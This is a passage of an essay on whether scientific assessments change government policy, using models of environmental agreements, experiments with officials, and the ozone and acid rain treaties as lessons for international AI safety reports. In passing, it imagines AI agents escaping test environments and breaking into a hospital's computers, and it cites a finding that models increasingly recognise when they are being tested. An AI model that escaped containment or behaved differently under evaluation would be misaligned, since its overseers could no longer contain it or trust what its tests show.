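A single decision-maker can ignore information it does not want, so learning more should never leave it worse off. In a negotiation, however, the other parties learn too, and their reactions can hurt everyone. Scholars have disagreed for decades about which effect is stronger. Oran Young thought that uncertainty makes agreement easier, because countries do not yet know who will win and lose. Richard Cooper thought that countries agree only once they have resolved most of the uncertainty.

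*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) supports Young's view. In their model, three countries expect equal benefits from an agreement but do not know which of them will benefit most. All three join if they negotiate before finding out, but at most two join if they find out first.

The twenty countries could have the same problem. Suppose a safeguard works only if every country contributes 10, and each expects to lose 100 in the disaster without it. All of them are willing to contribute. A report then shows that ten countries would lose 195 each and the other ten only 5 each. The low-risk countries will no longer contribute 10 to avoid a loss of 5, so the safeguard fails. The group loses a total of 2,000, which contributions totaling 200 would have prevented.

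Payments between countries could save the agreement. If each high-risk country paid a low-risk country 6 for joining, the low-risk country would gain 11 at a cost of 10, and the high-risk country would still be 179 better off. But the low-risk countries now know how strong their bargaining position is. Each could demand nearly 185 before its partner would prefer no agreement, so hard bargaining could delay or prevent the agreement.

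Finus and Pintassilgo's later paper, also titled *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, confirmed Na and Shin's discouraging result for more than three countries. They also found that payments between countries can reverse it. In their model, ten or more countries that can pay each other and know who wins and loses do better than countries that know nothing. Fujita also extended the model to many countries and allowed payments, but found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

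Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, showed that learning can do damage even when all countries are identical and none discovers that it is a winner or a loser. In their model, countries can sign a treaty whose members decide together whether to act. In the twenty-country example with b at 3, the treaty would have four members, each paying 10 and gaining 12. None would leave, because the remaining three would gain only 9 each by acting and so would stop. A fifth country would not join, because it would pay 10 for an extra 3. If a report doubled the estimate of harm, raising b to 6, two members would be enough to make action worthwhile and a third would have no reason to join, so membership would fall from four to two.

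Suppose b is equally likely to be 3 or 6. If countries have to decide before they know which, they go by the average of 4.5, and the treaty has three members. The twenty countries gain 240 on average, after costs. If a report settles the question first, four countries act when the harm is low and two when it is high, and the average gain falls to 210, because effort has shifted away from the case where it would do the most good. In Kolstad and Ulph's general result, learning increases the expected number of members while lowering the total benefit, so someone who counted signatures would wrongly conclude that learning had helped.

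But the loss of 30 is small compared with what the countries lose by leaving the work to each other, since full adoption would bring an average gain of 1,600. The result also depends on each country either acting fully or doing nothing. When Finus and Pintassilgo let countries choose how much to do, they found that learning about the size of a benefit common to all of them makes the group better off. Governments can usually make an AI rule somewhat stricter or looser, so this assumption seems closer to real policy.

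The danger is greater when a report reveals unequal stakes and countries have no way to compensate each other. Some of the inequality in AI is already obvious. The United States and China know that they host leading developers and would bear much of the cost of strict rules on them, so another report can do little to make them uncertain about their stakes again. If countries learned that they had little at stake and still joined a costly agreement without payment or pressure, that would be evidence against Na and Shin's explanation.

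### Experts who change what governments want

In all of these calculations, a report can change a government's estimates but not its aims. Some political scientists think that experts can change the aims as well.

Peter Haas set out the best-known version of this theory in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He argued that officials facing a complex technical problem are often unsure where their country's interest lies. They turn to specialists, whose explanation of the problem affects what the officials decide to pursue. He called networks of such specialists epistemic communities. Their members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project, which they pursue because they think it will make people better off.

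Suppose a finance ministry sees AI only as a source of economic growth and opposes compulsory testing. It then hires economists who believe a serious accident would put companies off using AI for years. The ministry may come to see testing as part of its growth policy. In the twenty-country example, its estimate of b could rise from 6 to 12 without any new measurement of the harm, because it now counts a benefit it used to ignore.

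On this account, the people matter more than the text. Experts take jobs in government and help create new institutions, and their influence continues through those institutions after readers have forgotten the report. The officials and advisers who comment on drafts of the Safety Report could influence policy in this way. Haas's theory predicts that governments with members of the network in influential posts will change policy sooner, and further, than similar governments without them. The theory would look weak if both groups changed policy at the same speed, or if ministers usually chose the policy first and then hired experts who agreed with it.

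AI researchers disagree about a great deal, but they may not need to agree on everything to form an epistemic community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who helped to spread the idea of nuclear arms control during the Cold War. He found that they were several factions with enough common ground to oppose their intellectual and political rivals. AI researchers who disagree about a licensing law could similarly work together to promote incident reporting.

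It is harder to show that the experts changed the outcome. The United States and the Soviet Union both had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war, so they might have reached some agreements without Adler's network. Barrett attributes the ozone treaty's success partly to trade restrictions, whereas others credit scientists with the treaty. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) also criticises the research that followed Haas for concentrating on scientists and single cases. If a researcher chooses a case because experts seemed important in it, the study will probably exaggerate their influence.

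### Why the same report can fail in March and succeed in July

Ministers can deal with only a few problems at a time, and a report may fail because they are busy with something else. John Kingdon developed a theory of this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent processes. Officials notice some problems and overlook others. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them. The political situation changes, for instance when voters' mood shifts or a new government takes office. Major change becomes likely when someone connects a problem to a proposal at a favourable political moment. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and these windows often close quickly.

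Suppose a report in March warns that AI agents can escape from test environments. The minister has no draft law and is busy with a budget, so nothing happens. In July, an agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Journalists ask what the government knew, and the minister's staff find the March report. If civil servants have drafted a law on incident reporting by then, and the governing party wants to look firm with technology companies, parliament may pass it by autumn. Without a draft, the minister might order an inquiry, and public interest might fade before it finished.

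Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that reports will affect policy in bursts, around accidents, elections and summits, and mostly where somebody has a proposal ready. This makes speed valuable. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out when officials were probably still looking for explanations. The theory also implies that a report without recommendations, such as the Safety Report, depends heavily on other people. It describes problems and possible measures, but somebody else has to turn a measure into a bill that a particular parliament could pass.

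Kingdon would be wrong if governments acted on reports at a steady rate, regardless of political events or the supply of proposals. In practice the theory is hard to test, because policy windows are easy to recognise after a law has passed, and a researcher who called every successful moment a window could explain any outcome. A fair test would identify the windows beforehand and then compare what governments did during and outside them.

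### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Even with a ready proposal and a favourable moment, officials may not want to use a particular report. In the early 2000s, David Cash, Ronald Mitchell and their colleagues compared environmental assessments to find out why some influenced decisions and many did not. They concluded that an assessment's influence depends on whether its intended users judge it relevant, credible and legitimate. An assessment is relevant, or "salient" in their terms, if it addresses a decision the user faces, credible if the user believes its evidence and arguments, and legitimate if the user considers the process fair, including its treatment of people with different interests and values.

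Each audience judges these qualities for itself, so the same assessment can be rated differently by different audiences. The narrower scope of the 2026 Safety Report, for example, makes it more relevant to some ministries than to others. An official may accept every measurement in a report and still reject it because nobody from a comparable country helped choose the questions.

Improving one quality can damage another. For example, giving governments a larger role in nominating the UN panel's experts might have made the panel more legitimate to developing countries but less credible to richer ones. More rounds of review might satisfy both groups, but they would delay the report and make it less relevant to urgent decisions.

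Cash and Mitchell's framework predicts that the same report will have different effects in different countries, depending on how officials there judge its relevance, credibility and fairness. It also predicts that a report will rarely influence an audience that finds it badly lacking in any one of these qualities. If governments often changed policy after dismissing a report on one of these grounds, that would count against the framework. A single report that officials rated highly and then ignored would not, because the drawbacks of acting could still have been too great. Researchers would need to ask officials for their judgments before the policy outcome was known. Otherwise they might call a report credible because it had influence, and then use its credibility to explain that influence.

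## Experiments: do officials act on evidence they are given?

No randomized experiment has tested whether the Safety Report changes what governments do, but economists and political scientists have run experiments on how mayors, councillors and development officials respond to evidence. Many of these officials wanted evidence and changed their minds when they got it. Whether officials then act seems to depend heavily on how easily the new measure fits into work they already do.

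### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

The clearest case of research changing a real policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors, run with the national association of municipalities, which holds a training convention for incoming mayors every four years. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to an optional 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue, and about 38% of those invited attended. An instructor explained how reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time, presented the results of several trials and showed a sample letter. Mayors who came also received a short written summary.

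Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which towns were in which group phoned the town halls. In the comparison group, about 32% of towns used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Most of the invited mayors stayed away, so the average gain across all invited towns was about 4 points.

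Some other results make it more likely that the effect was real. The estimate was about the same whether the interviewers asked mayors or tax officials. The tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, so the information apparently spread within the town halls. The session had no detectable effect on two other practices, financial incentives for paying on time and electronic purchasing. If mayors had wanted to impress the interviewers, they would probably have exaggerated those too.

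It is less clear that the research findings were the cause. The session also drew attention to tax collection, introduced some mayors to reminder letters and gave them a model to copy. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. This matters for the Safety Report, which presents evidence but makes no recommendations.

The letters were also easy to accept because they were cheap and politically harmless, and a town that sent them could expect more revenue whatever other towns did. In the terms of the twenty-country example, the adopter's own benefit exceeded its cost. Many AI safeguards would be harder for officials to accept.

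### American cities and their own trials

The Brazilian mayors heard about research from elsewhere. Officials might respond more strongly to evidence from their own city, especially if they helped to produce it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) examined 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that helps governments test small changes to their communications. In one trial, a city compared its usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one, but most of the trials (52) tested a message that the city had not sent before. City staff helped to design the messages, and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began.

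Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved what it had sent out since the trials. The cities had adopted a tested version after 20 of the 73 trials (27%), although 45% of the trials had found a statistically significant improvement. The table shows how adoption varied.

| Feature of the trial | Adoption with the feature | Adoption in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
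| City already sent this kind of message | 67% | 12% (new message) |
| Statistically significant improvement | 30% | 25% (no significant improvement) |
| Effect in the top third | 38% | 17% (bottom third) |
| Original staff member still there | 33% | 19% (staff had left) |
| Larger city | 32% | 22% (smaller city) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Researchers, government workers and staff of similar testing units had predicted, on average, that it would be 11 points, but it was 55. A city that already sent a yearly letter only had to change the wording, while a city whose trial had introduced a new letter had to find staff and set up a routine to send it again, which usually didn't happen. Cities dropped even two new messages that had improved results by more than 20 points.

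Nobody assigned these features at random, so the table is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Brazilian experiment. Departments that already send letters might be better run. But DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap between trials within a single city, and about the same gap for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They therefore attribute most of the gap to organisational inertia.

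Evidence mattered more when cities were changing messages they already sent. They adopted 90% of the changes that produced a statistically significant improvement and 45% of the others, though these figures come from only 21 trials. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees ranked having decision-makers make the changes a priority first, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. The researchers estimate that the cities gained only about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

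Cities also used the evidence less directly. After 22% of the trials, staff said the work had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or to run further trials. This was more common after statistically significant results, and did not depend on whether the original message was new. The analysis is exploratory and relies on what staff chose to mention. But an international assessment probably influences governments more in this way than by getting them to copy a specific measure, so a count of exact copies would miss some of its effect.

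Two other studies that DellaVigna and colleagues discuss suggest that the pattern extends beyond letters. Kremer and colleagues (2019) found that projects with American aid funding were three times as likely to reach a large scale if they used an existing distribution network, although such projects may also have been cheaper. Wang and Yang (2022) studied 633 policies that China had tested regionally and found that the central government extended 54% of them nationwide, a high rate for a national government. But the trial regions were often unrepresentative and local politicians made extra efforts during the trials, so the results were a poor guide to how well a policy would work elsewhere.

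### How officials read evidence

Officials have to understand and believe a finding before they can act on it. Hjort and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, using studies of programmes for young children. The officials first guessed how much such a programme would raise test scores in their own town. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn what a study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, by the researchers' rough conversion, so they seem to have been curious about the findings.

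Officials who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way toward it on average, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. They responded as much to American studies as to studies from Colombia and Jamaica, which is mildly encouraging for an international report that has to use evidence from a few countries to inform many. However, the researchers had no comparable Brazilian study, which officials might have trusted more.

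The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. By the rules of probability, the officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier opinions, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

Vivalt and Coville (*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, 2023) found related mistakes among 400 policymakers, development staff and researchers, recruited mainly at events and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw hypothetical results, chosen at random to be better or worse than they had expected, with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals (the range of effects consistent with the data), and assigned new probabilities.

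Good news roughly doubled the odds that participants moved their estimate more than halfway to the new result. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, though some of the tests for this were inconclusive. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six studies. The participant would be too confident and would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points, when a correct reading would give 4.1. The policymakers started with higher and more confident expectations than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

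The participants took some account of uncertainty in another part of the study, where 308 of them divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. They knew that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Larger estimated effects of cash transfers raised their share by 7.1 points, while wide confidence intervals lowered it by 8.4 points and raised the share for research by 5.7 points. So some officials respond to uncertain evidence by paying for better evidence, as several researchers who wrote about the evidence dilemma want governments to do.

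Participants also took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. The Safety Report could therefore state how many models or incidents a finding rests on, beside any statistical range.

Danish local politicians favoured evidence that confirmed their existing views. Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials, and no preference for good news. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues report survey experiments in which 954 Danish local politicians judged from simple figures which of two service providers performed better. When the labels showed that one provider was public and the other private, politicians were more likely to misread figures that conflicted with their views on privatisation. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but politicians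 given more evidence relied more on their existing views.

The subject may explain much of the difference. Privatisation divides Danish parties, whereas a Brazilian mayor has little political reason to reject a study of toddlers in Jamaica. AI policy could resemble either case, depending on the finding. A finding about how models behave in tests probably conflicts with few officials' views, but one about whether voluntary commitments work bears directly on an argument over regulation. A longer report on the second kind of finding may not persuade a sceptical minister any better than a short one.

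### Groups that must avoid a shared loss

None of these officials had to worry about what a rival would do. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied that problem in the laboratory, with students in place of governments. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put the students into groups of ten and gave each person chips to keep or contribute to a common pool. If the group contributed at least 150 of its 200 chips, each member avoided a loss of €15. The students could propose targets and make pledges beforehand, but nobody could enforce a pledge.

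Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed, as the theory of such games predicts. Participants still promised contributions, but they contributed too little.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of uncertainty about the tipping point in steps. Groups often succeeded when the range was small and almost always failed when it was larger. The change was abrupt, as Barrett's theory predicts.

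These games show that shared information can produce cooperation without enforcement powers, even when each participant could save money by giving less, but the information has to be precise. The participants also trusted the experimenter's description of the threshold and the loss. But a government has to decide whether to believe the scientists, and its negotiators may have to answer to companies and voters who don't believe them.

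### Experiments on evidence about AI

Few experiments have given officials information about AI. In one of the largest, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy on behalf of a think tank. Some messages told a story and others gave expert information. Legislators' offices were more likely to follow links in either kind of message than in a neutral one, and stories worked about as well as expert information. This is evidence of influence on the agenda at most, since following a link takes little effort and doesn't commit a legislator to supporting a bill.

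DellaVigna and colleagues also list a 2022 study by Mehmood and colleagues, who trained 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan on AI. The study measured the ministers' support for AI in policy, not whether they decided to regulate it. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers gave officials evidence on AI safety and then checked whether their government changed a rule.

### From a tax letter to an international report

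The experiments on real decisions suggest that the AI reports will have most effect where a government already has a routine for using them. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models, so its staff could redesign their tests in response to the Safety Report's finding that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A country without such an institute would first have to create one or persuade another agency to take on the work. On this evidence, setting up a testing institute might increase the next report's influence more than citing another hundred studies would.

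A briefing may also work better than a document alone. The Brazilian mayors had an instructor, time for questions, a trusted host and a sample letter, though we cannot tell from the experiment which of these mattered. Members of the Safety Report's advisory panel could provide some of the same help by explaining the findings to ministries in their own countries. A sample letter is harder to supply without making recommendations, but a report can describe a measure in enough detail for a willing government to copy it.

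International reports probably have less influence than these results suggest. A mayor can order a reminder letter more or less alone, but a compulsory testing law needs a minister, a parliament and a budget, and the companies that would bear its cost can lobby against it. Some of its benefits would go to other countries, and officials may fear that a rival will gain an advantage by not adopting a similar law. Hjort and colleagues warn that changing officials' beliefs may be less likely to change policy when the policy is costly, technically demanding or politically sensitive. The American cities often failed to keep even cheap measures that had worked in their own trials.

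The experiments may also understate what a report can do. City leaders may have neglected a letter about parking fines because it was unimportant, while the prospect of a serious AI accident can get a prime minister's attention. The city employees said they most needed decision-makers to give the work priority, and a report that heads of government discuss at a summit may attract that priority. Reports can also change how officials think over many years, or inform citizens who then put pressure on a government. Hjort and colleagues note that their experiment could not capture such effects.

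A randomised test of a whole international report is hardly possible. There are fewer than 200 national governments, and because they talk to each other and the report is public, none could serve as a clean comparison. Researchers could still test parts of the process, for example by briefing a random half of the technology agencies in American and Indian states on the Safety Report's findings about testing, then comparing the two groups' rules for buying AI systems a year later. Such a trial could show whether the briefing changed a domestic rule, but not whether the United States or China would accept a burdensome limit on its own developers while the other was still deciding.

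## Ozone and acid rain: assessments followed by national action

Governments have sometimes restricted their own companies when rival countries did not. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although European governments refused to follow. By 1990 the Europeans had changed their position, and governments agreed to phase out CFCs altogether. European countries also made a series of agreements on sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain. In both cases the evidence came from scientists with no powers of their own, which makes these the most encouraging precedents for the AI reports, though it is hard to tell how much of the action the evidence caused.

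### From rival reports to a joint assessment

Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light, so losing part of it would cause more skin cancer.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the reaction in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. The agency issued its ban a year later, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

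The ban was easy to accept because giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice. In Europe the public cared less and companies resisted more. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government had close ties to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. Most European governments settled for voluntary codes.

Governments and companies also had a choice of reports to cite. In an account that Gibson (2015) posted on a University of Nottingham blog, one of the scientists involved recalled at least six or seven assessments in about two years around 1980, from NASA, the European Community, the British government and others. Industry focused more on their differences than on what they had in common. The scientist therefore worked with colleagues abroad toward a single international assessment to replace separate German, British and American documents.

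That effort had some success in 1980 and more in 1985, when the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and other bodies produced a three-volume assessment. The assessment, published in full in 1986, concluded that continued growth in CFCs would lead to large ozone losses. The science was still uncertain, but a reluctant government could no longer so easily cite a report of its own that reached a different conclusion.

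The most alarming news came from outside the assessments. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% between 1957 and 1984, which the models of the time had not predicted. By 1987 the "hole" in the ozone layer was as large as the United States. Sunstein thinks this discovery transformed the politics of the negotiations, and that the joint assessment was perhaps equally important. The discovery and the assessment came within about a year of each other, so we cannot separate their effects.

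### Montreal, the Trends Panel and London

Governments signed a first ozone treaty in Vienna in 1985, but it mainly committed them to cooperate on research. Serious talks on cutting CFCs began in December 1986. By then DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, supported an international freeze on emissions. It had made progress on substitutes and wanted as many countries as possible to join so that production would not move to countries outside the agreement.

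The Reagan administration's budget office opposed strong controls, while the EPA favoured them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by showing that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even using industry's cost estimate. Meanwhile, the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask the president for aggressive action.

More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, while the European Community had wanted only a freeze. The Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and froze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before they had to make cuts.

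In 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had set up, concluded that CFCs were the primary cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone was also declining worldwide. Sunstein lists the panel among the influences on the Montreal talks, but governments had already signed the treaty, so its findings can help explain only later events. DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the European Community now pressed for a clear timetable.

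The tightening between 1987 and 1990 is better evidence of scientific influence than the original treaty, because a company and a group of governments changed position after a specific new finding. It is still not proof, because the companies may have had other motives. Sunstein finds the reasons for the American producers' shift unclear and mentions public relations, modest profits on CFCs and the prospect of selling substitutes that foreign competitors could not yet match. ICI also came to see substitutes as a commercial opportunity.

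Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances, according to UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion* (2022).

### The engineers who knew what worked

The Montreal Protocol also made scientific assessment a permanent part of the treaty. Article 6, quoted in a summary by the US agency NOAA, requires governments to review their controls in light of current knowledge and convene "appropriate panels of experts". Three panels now report about every four years, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

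*Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) presents the views of people who worked on the treaty. They describe a strategy of "start and strengthen", in which governments begin with limited controls and tighten them as knowledge improves. Governments kept control over the rules, but the participants report that the expert panels' advice reaches countries unedited. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments negotiate every line of the summary.

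The technology panel solved a problem that atmospheric scientists could not, as Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, explains in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Rand, an American research organisation, and the National Academy of Sciences had both studied how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. They relied on industry surveys and interviews, and the academy also included a few industry experts. Opinions varied widely, but Rand concluded that the largest possible cut at any price was 25%, and the academy put it at 50%. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to show that these limits were too low.

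The new panel brought in engineers from industry to report which substitutes worked, something a minister, or even an atmospheric chemist, could not have done. If a company cleaned its circuit boards with a CFC solvent, its engineers could test a replacement on the production line and tell the panel whether the boards still worked, what the change cost and which problems remained. Engineers from other companies could then check those claims against their own experience.

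Many companies used CFCs without making them, which probably helped, because they had no CFC sales to protect and could save money by learning from each other. In the twenty-country example, this corresponds to scientists raising governments' estimates of the benefit of acting and engineers lowering governments' estimates of the cost. The engineers could do much of this without recommending a policy, since showing that a new solvent works doesn't settle whether a government should ban the old one.

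Ho and colleagues name the ozone treaty's scientific panel as a precedent for an international commission on advanced AI. If Parson is right, the technology panel is at least as good a model. Engineers from banks, hospitals and software companies could report which safeguards stop attacks by AI agents, and at what cost. They would know less about safeguards inside the models, so governments would depend much more on the developers for those. The developers' position is closer to that of DuPont, which made CFCs, than to that of a company that used them to clean circuit boards.

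### Scientists, engineers or self-interest?

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with gathering information, passing it to governments and manufacturers, and helping them write their policies on CFCs. This account fits the American case well, since the EPA pressed for strong controls inside a sceptical administration. It fits Britain less well, because although British scientists discovered the ozone hole, their government was still among the main opponents of deep cuts two years later. Haas could reply that expertise matters only when experts have access to decisions, but then we need to explain why some governments gave them more access than others.

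Sunstein and Barrett stress national self-interest. The EPA estimated what the United States would gain from applying the Montreal Protocol's terms, either alone or together with the rest of the world. Sunstein takes the figures from Barrett's work.

| Billions of 1985 dollars, United States only | Acting alone | All countries comply |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
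| Net gain | 1,352 | 3,554 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. The calculation depends on projections of skin cancer up to 2165, and Sunstein accepts that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look attractive. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, acting alone would still have been worthwhile, with benefits of about $137 billion for $21 billion in costs.

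This is a strong explanation of why the United States led. It also limits what we can learn about AI from the ozone case, because it means that the most important country did not face a prisoners' dilemma. Daniel Magraw, whose response appears with the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, questions whether cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method. That is a fair reason for caution about the exact numbers, but Sunstein's argument depends only on American officials having believed they would gain.

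They believed it largely because of scientific work. Nobody could have put a value on preventing skin cancer without an estimate of how much ozone CFCs would destroy. Self-interest and science are therefore partly the same explanation, because researchers showed the United States where its interest lay. In 1982, American delegates to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. By 1985 the United States was warning that ozone levels could collapse. A new administration had also taken office between 1977 and 1982, but the American position seems to have weakened and strengthened with officials' reading of the evidence.

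Self-interest explains Europe's response less well. Fair-skinned Europeans faced the same kind of cancer risk as fair-skinned Americans, yet their governments spent a decade resisting controls. Company interests probably explain much of the difference. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Robert Falkner argues that because ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution, the companies that controlled the technology had great influence. He accepts that regulation pushed companies to innovate, but thinks many accounts give governments too much credit. The engineers Parson describes also fit this explanation, since even a convinced government would have struggled to ban CFCs in refrigerators without workable substitutes.

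The Montreal Protocol was hard to achieve. In *Contrasting Approaches*, Benedick (1999) complained about "revisionists" who dismissed it as an easy victory once climate negotiations had stalled. He had led the American delegation, so he had a reason to defend the achievement, but the history supports him. Until the mid-1980s an agreement looked very unlikely, and European governments accused the United States of scare-mongering.

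The ozone treaty had enforcement powers that the scientists lacked. It restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and Sunstein thinks these sanctions gave countries a strong incentive to comply. Governments also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90% of CFCs, and many developing countries would probably have refused to make cuts without help. The treaty's nearly universal membership is therefore poor evidence that a report can shape national policy by itself.

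Action outside the treaty is more relevant to that question. The United States banned aerosols nine years before Montreal, and several countries cut CFCs before the protocol took effect, by more than it required. Sunstein cautions that some of them may have acted early because they expected binding rules.

### Acid rain and the sulphur agreements

The agreements on acid rain had no comparable trade restrictions, so they are in some ways a closer parallel to AI. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, recounts how scientists in the 1960s began to link sulphur dioxide from continental Europe to acid lakes in Scandinavia. Several governments doubted that pollution could travel so far, but studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed that it did.

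In 1979 European and North American countries signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. They promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and, as far as possible, to reduce it, but set no numerical targets. In 1984 they agreed to finance a shared monitoring programme, which collects data on emissions, how pollutants travel and where they land. Norway and Britain could then discuss British sulphur using measurements that both had helped to pay for.

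The 1985 Helsinki Protocol set the first binding target, requiring its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Britain and the United States belonged to the convention but did not join this protocol. The 30% figure was simple, but it did not reflect how much damage a country's sulphur did or how much a cut would cost.

Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, developed a computer model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). It combined each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, where the sulphur came down, and how much the soil and water there could tolerate. It then searched for the cheapest set of cuts that would protect the ecosystems to the degree governments chose.

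Suppose that a group of lakes must receive 10 tonnes less sulphur a year. Half of the sulphur country A emits lands there, but only a tenth of country B's does. Cutting a tonne costs €400 in A and €200 in B. Country A could protect the lakes by cutting 20 tonnes, for €8,000. Country B would have to cut 100 tonnes, for €20,000, despite its lower cost per tonne. Equal cuts would be about 17 tonnes each and cost €10,000 in total. The cheapest plan therefore puts the whole burden on A, and ministers still have to decide whether that is fair.

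*Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that countries made the 1985 agreement without an integrated model like RAINS, and that negotiators had only recently begun to use models on problems where "no compulsory action can be imposed". For the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, negotiators used RAINS to set a different cut for each country. According to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*, it was the first computer model at the centre of a major environmental negotiation. The institute is praising its own work, but Isaksen also reports that the Oslo cuts came from a modelled link between emissions and damage to ecosystems.

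RAINS resembles the maps of policy options that Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend. Governments set the goal, and the model calculated the cost of different ways to reach it. Negotiators were free to reject any result, but they could argue about the same calculation instead of bringing rival studies.

In *European Acid Rain* (1993), the political scientist Marc Levy offered an explanation of how such agreements could work without penalties. He called it "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that show the betting at racecourses. Countries' commitments and emissions were displayed for everyone to compare, and a government that lagged behind risked embarrassment at the next meeting and criticism from its own environmental groups. This pressure depends on comparable figures, so much of it came from the work of the scientists who ran the monitoring, even though they made no recommendations.

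### Did the sulphur protocol reduce emissions?

Sulphur emissions fell substantially in the countries that joined the 1985 protocol. But joining was voluntary, and countries already planning cuts had more reason to join. Researchers have tried to separate the protocol's effect from the effect of these plans.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) compared European countries that ratified the 1985 protocol with countries that did not, and accounted for joining being voluntary. It found that members had made significant cuts but that the protocol itself had "no discernible effect". *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) used a longer record and more countries, and found no significant effect of either the 1985 or the 1994 protocol.

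Isaksen thought both studies had missed something. Governments may have started cutting emissions before the protocol was in force, and Aakvik and Tjøtta had given each country its own long-term trend, which could absorb part of the effect they were looking for. Isaksen instead built a "synthetic" twin for each member, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose earlier emissions had followed a similar path. The estimated effect is the difference between a country's emissions and its twin's after the starting date.

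| Study | Data | Estimated effect of the 1985 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Ringquist and Kostadinova | 19 European countries, 1980–1994 | None discernible |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | None significant |
| Isaksen, starting in 1980 | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | Emissions 22% lower after ten years |
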